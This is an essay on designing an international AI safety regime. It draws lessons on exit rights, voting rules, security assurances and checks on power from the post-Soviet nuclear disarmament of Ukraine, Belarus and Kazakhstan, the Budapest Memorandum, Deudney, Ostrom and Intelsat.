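A few rules bind states regardless of which treaties they sign. A government that withdrew from every treaty on slavery and genocide would still break international law by practising either, and hardly anyone considers that tyrannical. Those bans don't give any institution much power, because enforcing them doesn't require inspecting the world's computers. Making a ban permanent is worrying mainly when some institution must keep enforcing it indefinitely.

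An agreement could therefore let a state leave the institution's budget, meetings and joint research, but still hold it to the ban and the inspections for as long as the members kept renewing them. If too few members voted to renew, the ban would end for everyone.

The voting rule then matters a great deal. Suppose ten members vote independently every five years, and each has a 90% chance of wanting to renew. If renewal takes all ten votes, the regime survives a given vote only 35% of the time. If it takes seven, the regime survives 99% of the time. Now suppose the danger has passed, and each member has only a 30% chance of wanting to renew. The seven-vote rule ends the regime 99% of the time. If the regime continued by default and abolishing it took seven votes, it would still survive 35% of the time.

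This answers only part of the objection. A small member that wanted to leave would have to persuade three others to vote against renewal. If the United States or China refused to renew, the other nine votes might count for little. A vote to end the regime would also matter only if the enforcer had to obey it.

### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

The best test of whether a territory can leave and still accept a worldwide prohibition began in December 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved, and its nuclear weapons were suddenly in four countries. Russia kept its share. Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* has these estimates and dates for the others:

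| State | Strategic warheads in 1991 | Tactical warheads in 1991 | Joined the NPT | Last strategic weapon left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 100 | 725 | July 1993 | November 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | Uncertain | February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Ukraine | 1,900 | 2,275 | December 1994 | June 1996 |

Other governments recognised the new states before negotiating disarmament with them. In May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, under which the new states came very close to inheriting a floor of arms-control obligations. All four successor states took over the Soviet Union's obligations under START, a 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, and had to allow its inspections throughout their territory. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time".

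Ukraine bargained hardest. In November 1993, its parliament offered to dismantle only 42% of the warheads, in return for security assurances and foreign aid. Russia and the United States rejected this. But Russia's parliament had refused to let START take effect until all three states joined the NPT, so Ukraine was holding up a treaty that both powers wanted. In January 1994, they offered better terms. Russia would dismantle the warheads and send some of their uranium back to Ukraine as reactor fuel, and the United States would help pay for the work. Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December, the day it received its assurances in Budapest.

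The process took almost five years. Other states could tolerate the delay partly because Ukraine never had operational control of the weapons on its soil. A new state that inherited a data centre might be able to use it on its first day. The nearest AI equivalent to Ukraine's lack of control would be chips or encrypted weights that don't work without keys held in several other countries.

### Promises to those who give up a dangerous capability

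In the Budapest Memorandum, published by the United Nations as *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion against it. They also repeated an earlier pledge on not using nuclear weapons and agreed to consult if a problem arose. The only help they promised was to seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.

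The Americans deliberately kept the wording weak. The English text has "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian texts have words that mean "guarantees". According to Averre's *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*, Steven Pifer, an American negotiator, had instructions to get both delegations to put on record that they understood the word in its English sense. When the Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word, he said it would not send troops.

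Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and its foreign minister declined to attend a planned consultation in Paris. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine.

Hoffman argues in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* that such assurances have failed in all three countries. Belarus let Russian forces invade Ukraine from its territory. In 2023 it accepted Russian tactical nuclear weapons and blamed the broken Budapest promises. Kazakhstan has avoided invasion, but Hoffman attributes this to Russian restraint and Kazakhstan's own careful diplomacy. Hoffman wants the United States to stop offering assurances and to make future disarmament deals only with commitments as strong as NATO's Article 5, or with a fixed timetable for joining an alliance.

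Of the three states that gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, Ukraine got a bad deal, but Belarus and Kazakhstan did not. Nobody has attacked Kazakhstan. None of the three has built a nuclear weapon, so the rest of the world got most of what it wanted. Keeping the weapons would not have been easy for Ukraine. Pifer points out that the infrastructure for maintaining them was mostly in Russia, and he doubts that NATO or the European Union would have welcomed a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

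Russia's breach still harms future agreements. *Damage Control* (Budjeryn and Umland, 2021) argues that because the Budapest Memorandum linked Ukraine's security to the NPT, the breach also undermined the rationale of the non-proliferation regime. In polls that Hoffman cites, about 30% of Ukrainians wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994, and 73% wanted them back in December 2024.

Doubt about promises also makes disarmament more expensive. Suppose an invasion would cost a country $500 billion, and its risk of invasion is 2% with a powerful AI system and 10% without one. If the country disarms, a foreign promise of protection lowers the risk to 2%, but only if the promise is kept. A country that is 90% sure of the promise adds 0.8 percentage points to its risk by disarming, so $4 billion would compensate it. If it is only 50% sure, it adds 4 points and would want $20 billion.

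States that want others to give up frontier AI could therefore rely less on promises and more on upfront payment in forms that are hard to take back, such as power stations. Where they do make promises, they should say exactly what each of them will do. Leonid Kuchma, who signed at Budapest as Ukraine's president, told Averre that any new arrangement must specify "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances". A stronger guarantee from a single protector might not be enough, since Ukraine's attacker was one of the states that had given it assurances.

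Belarus gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil and later hosted Russia's. Its example also suggests that a ban on small states building frontier AI should stop them from hosting a great power's banned project.

### Limits on the global body

The simplest way to restrain a global regulator is to list its powers and give it no others. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes something similar for the American government, with safeguards against political favouritism. The government could block a model only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. However, the automated research category could cover a great deal of ordinary AI research. Amodei also thinks governments may need more aggressive powers, perhaps relatively soon.

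The regime's listed powers could also expire after different periods. A limit on chip clusters might last ten years, while a power to question researchers might lapse after one, because governments can more easily use that power against their critics.

Dividing control makes it harder for one government to take over the rest. Inspectors could work for a different body from the one that orders penalties, and each inspection team could include people from rival states. Inspectors would also need to be independent of the AI companies they inspect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that evaluators who work inside an AI company for a fifth of its staff's pay will eventually apply for jobs there. An agreement could require that inspectors be paid well and barred from joining those companies for some years after they leave.

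Rules about who holds the keys can protect against one kind of abuse but make another easier. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project with nine founding states, whose leaders would all have access to switches that turn off its data centres. If any leader could use a switch alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one would is 37%. That risk may be acceptable if a shutdown only delays research, but not if hospitals run on the same computers. Decrypting the model weights would require six of the nine to agree. The higher threshold makes sense because a government that misused the weights could do lasting harm.

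Anyone the regime restricts needs access to an independent tribunal, which Yassin Kadi lacked at the UN when it placed him under sanctions. Courts can be dangerously slow when the disputed order stops a training run, so the rules could treat these orders differently from restrictions on people. An order to stop a run would remain in force during an appeal, because the developer can restart the run if it wins. A restriction on a person would lapse after, say, fourteen days unless the tribunal had seen the evidence and confirmed the restriction. A government could still win approval for an abusive restriction with well-forged evidence, but it could no longer prolong one for months simply by stalling.

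The regime should also have no power over movement or speech. Most states already accept that people may leave any country under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the covenant lets states restrict this right for national security. An AI agreement could rule out AI risk as a ground for stopping someone at a border. The floor would then protect the right to leave, as Nozick's framework does.

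Protecting speech would be a bigger concession, because without the draft agreement's ban on publishing some AI research, inspectors would have to lower the compute limits faster. Members could instead ban funded, organised work on a short list of methods and leave publication to national law. Some dangerous ideas would still spread, so this makes sense only if dangerous systems continue to need a lot of hardware.

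### Deudney's mutual restraint

Written limits need to be enforced, and a stronger authority set up to enforce them would need limits of its own. Daniel Deudney proposes that the parties restrain one another instead. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nothing restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nothing restrains their ruler. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order whose members can check but not command each other.

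His main historical example is the United States from 1787 to 1861, when the states had their own militias and the central government had only a small army. For AI, American and Chinese inspectors could work in each other's data centres. Either government could halt a training run in the other country but could not order one.

In the American case, eleven southern states tried to secede to protect slavery, which the union had left to the states, and the two sides fought a civil war. The central government came out much stronger, and in 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not leave on its own. The war also freed four million people, but it shows that an order without a ruler may not survive a serious dispute about exit.

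Mutual restraint also depends on a rough balance of power. A state whose AI was far ahead could expel the other side's inspectors and dare it to respond. The arrangement would have to slow the leader while both sides could still enforce it.

### Ostrom's polycentric governance

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) studies communities that manage shared resources without a central ruler. One is Törbel, a Swiss village where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. The villagers monitored compliance themselves and fined offenders.

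Elinor Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a single global treaty. Her approach, *polycentric governance*, has many partly independent authorities deal with the same problem at different levels. For AI, a national regulator, a cloud provider, a chip supplier and an insurer might each be able to stop a reckless project. If someone captured one of them, the others could still act.

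Polycentric governance works less well when a single failure can cause a disaster. The Swiss village of Törbel could fine a man for grazing an extra cow and suffer little lasting harm. Ostrom found that lasting commons institutions usually punish first offences lightly, which is sensible only if everyone survives the first offence. A single banned training run could be catastrophic. If one authority allows a dangerous project, the others can't prevent it through their own restrictions unless they control something the project needs.

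*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a polycentric system for AI with federalism and checks and balances. It says its mechanisms rely on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies, and it leaves other systems for separate study. The proposal therefore offers little help with China, whose agreement any worldwide minimum standard would need. Ostrom's polycentric approach seems better suited to testing models and reporting accidents, where many authorities can learn from each other's mistakes.

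### Who would govern

Someone has to administer the minimum safety rules, and the main candidates are every state jointly, the rival great powers together, or a group of democracies that other states join later.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), published by the Toda Peace Institute in response to Amodei's essay, argues for including all states. Ryan argues that a closed coalition would struggle with verification, because it couldn't see what was happening in the countries it excluded, and with legitimacy, because those countries would have no part in writing the rules. He wants a broader body working with the UN to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Under his proposal, the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the testing standards.

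The verification argument is very strong against a coalition without China. The legitimacy argument has some support from finance, where governments with little say in the rules have often complied only on paper. But a body of nearly 200 states would be slow, and about half of them are autocracies. Ryan acknowledges that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after a decade, when the United States rejected the draft. His conclusion that governments should start earlier is reasonable, but that would not stop a great power from walking out.

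Joint control by the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that the two should unite against an AI that could destroy both, as warring factions sometimes do against an immediate threat. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, made the more modest proposal that the two governments share their worries about losing control of AI and begin to discuss slowing its development.

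Mistrust between the two governments would help here, because each would watch the other closely. It would help a third country or the journalist much less, because both governments might be happy to ignore them. If the two agreed to dominate everyone else, no outside power could easily stop them.

Supporters of starting with democracies worry more about authoritarian states taking the lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead and already have a substantial advantage in compute, though Anthropic would gain from an American lead. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a democratic project, only 31% agreed. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies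 representation by a hundred million, while then including the whole world multiplies it by only about ten more. That is a good argument against dictatorship, but it is unlikely to satisfy the billions of people left out of a democratic project.

Which governments to admit may depend on what the body does. A coalition that builds advanced AI has reason to exclude governments that might misuse the technology. A body that only enforces prohibitions can include them more safely, and it needs the United States and China because it can't force either to comply. Joint control by two great powers is most dangerous over new prohibitions and appointments to the tribunal, so smaller states could have the deciding votes on both.

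### Interim terms and the Intelsat precedent

Forethought's plan is for a project that builds AI, so its centre would be far more powerful than a floor's inspectors, but a floor could borrow the plan's time limit. The founding treaty would be explicitly temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The reasoning is that nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, so the first attempt shouldn't be final.

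Intelsat is the precedent for a leading power giving up majority control of an important technology on roughly the schedule it had promised. The United States and its allies founded the organisation in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision also needed at least 12.5% from other members. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40% and began moving management from an American company to Intelsat itself.

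The United States had less to lose in that case. It also needed other countries to build or accept ground stations, so it could hardly run a worldwide system without their consent. A state that led a successful AGI project might soon no longer need anyone's consent, and five years after AGI could be far too late to ask it to share power. The first renegotiation of a floor should have a fixed date, perhaps three years after the floor begins, while other states can still withhold chips or keys.

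The voting rules in Forethought's draft also need attention, because they could let the United States pass any decision alone. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15%, and other countries and companies the rest. Major decisions, including treaty amendments, need two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 52% out of the remaining 77%, or 67.5% of the votes, which is just over the two-thirds threshold. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text omits that condition.

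Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier AI would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a commitment that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Ukraine accepted a similar bargain in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances that its sovereignty would be respected. Russia, which had given those assurances, invaded in 2014. An outside country would have more reason to trust the project's commitment if it also held one of the keys to the project's computers, so that members couldn't use them against it without its consent.
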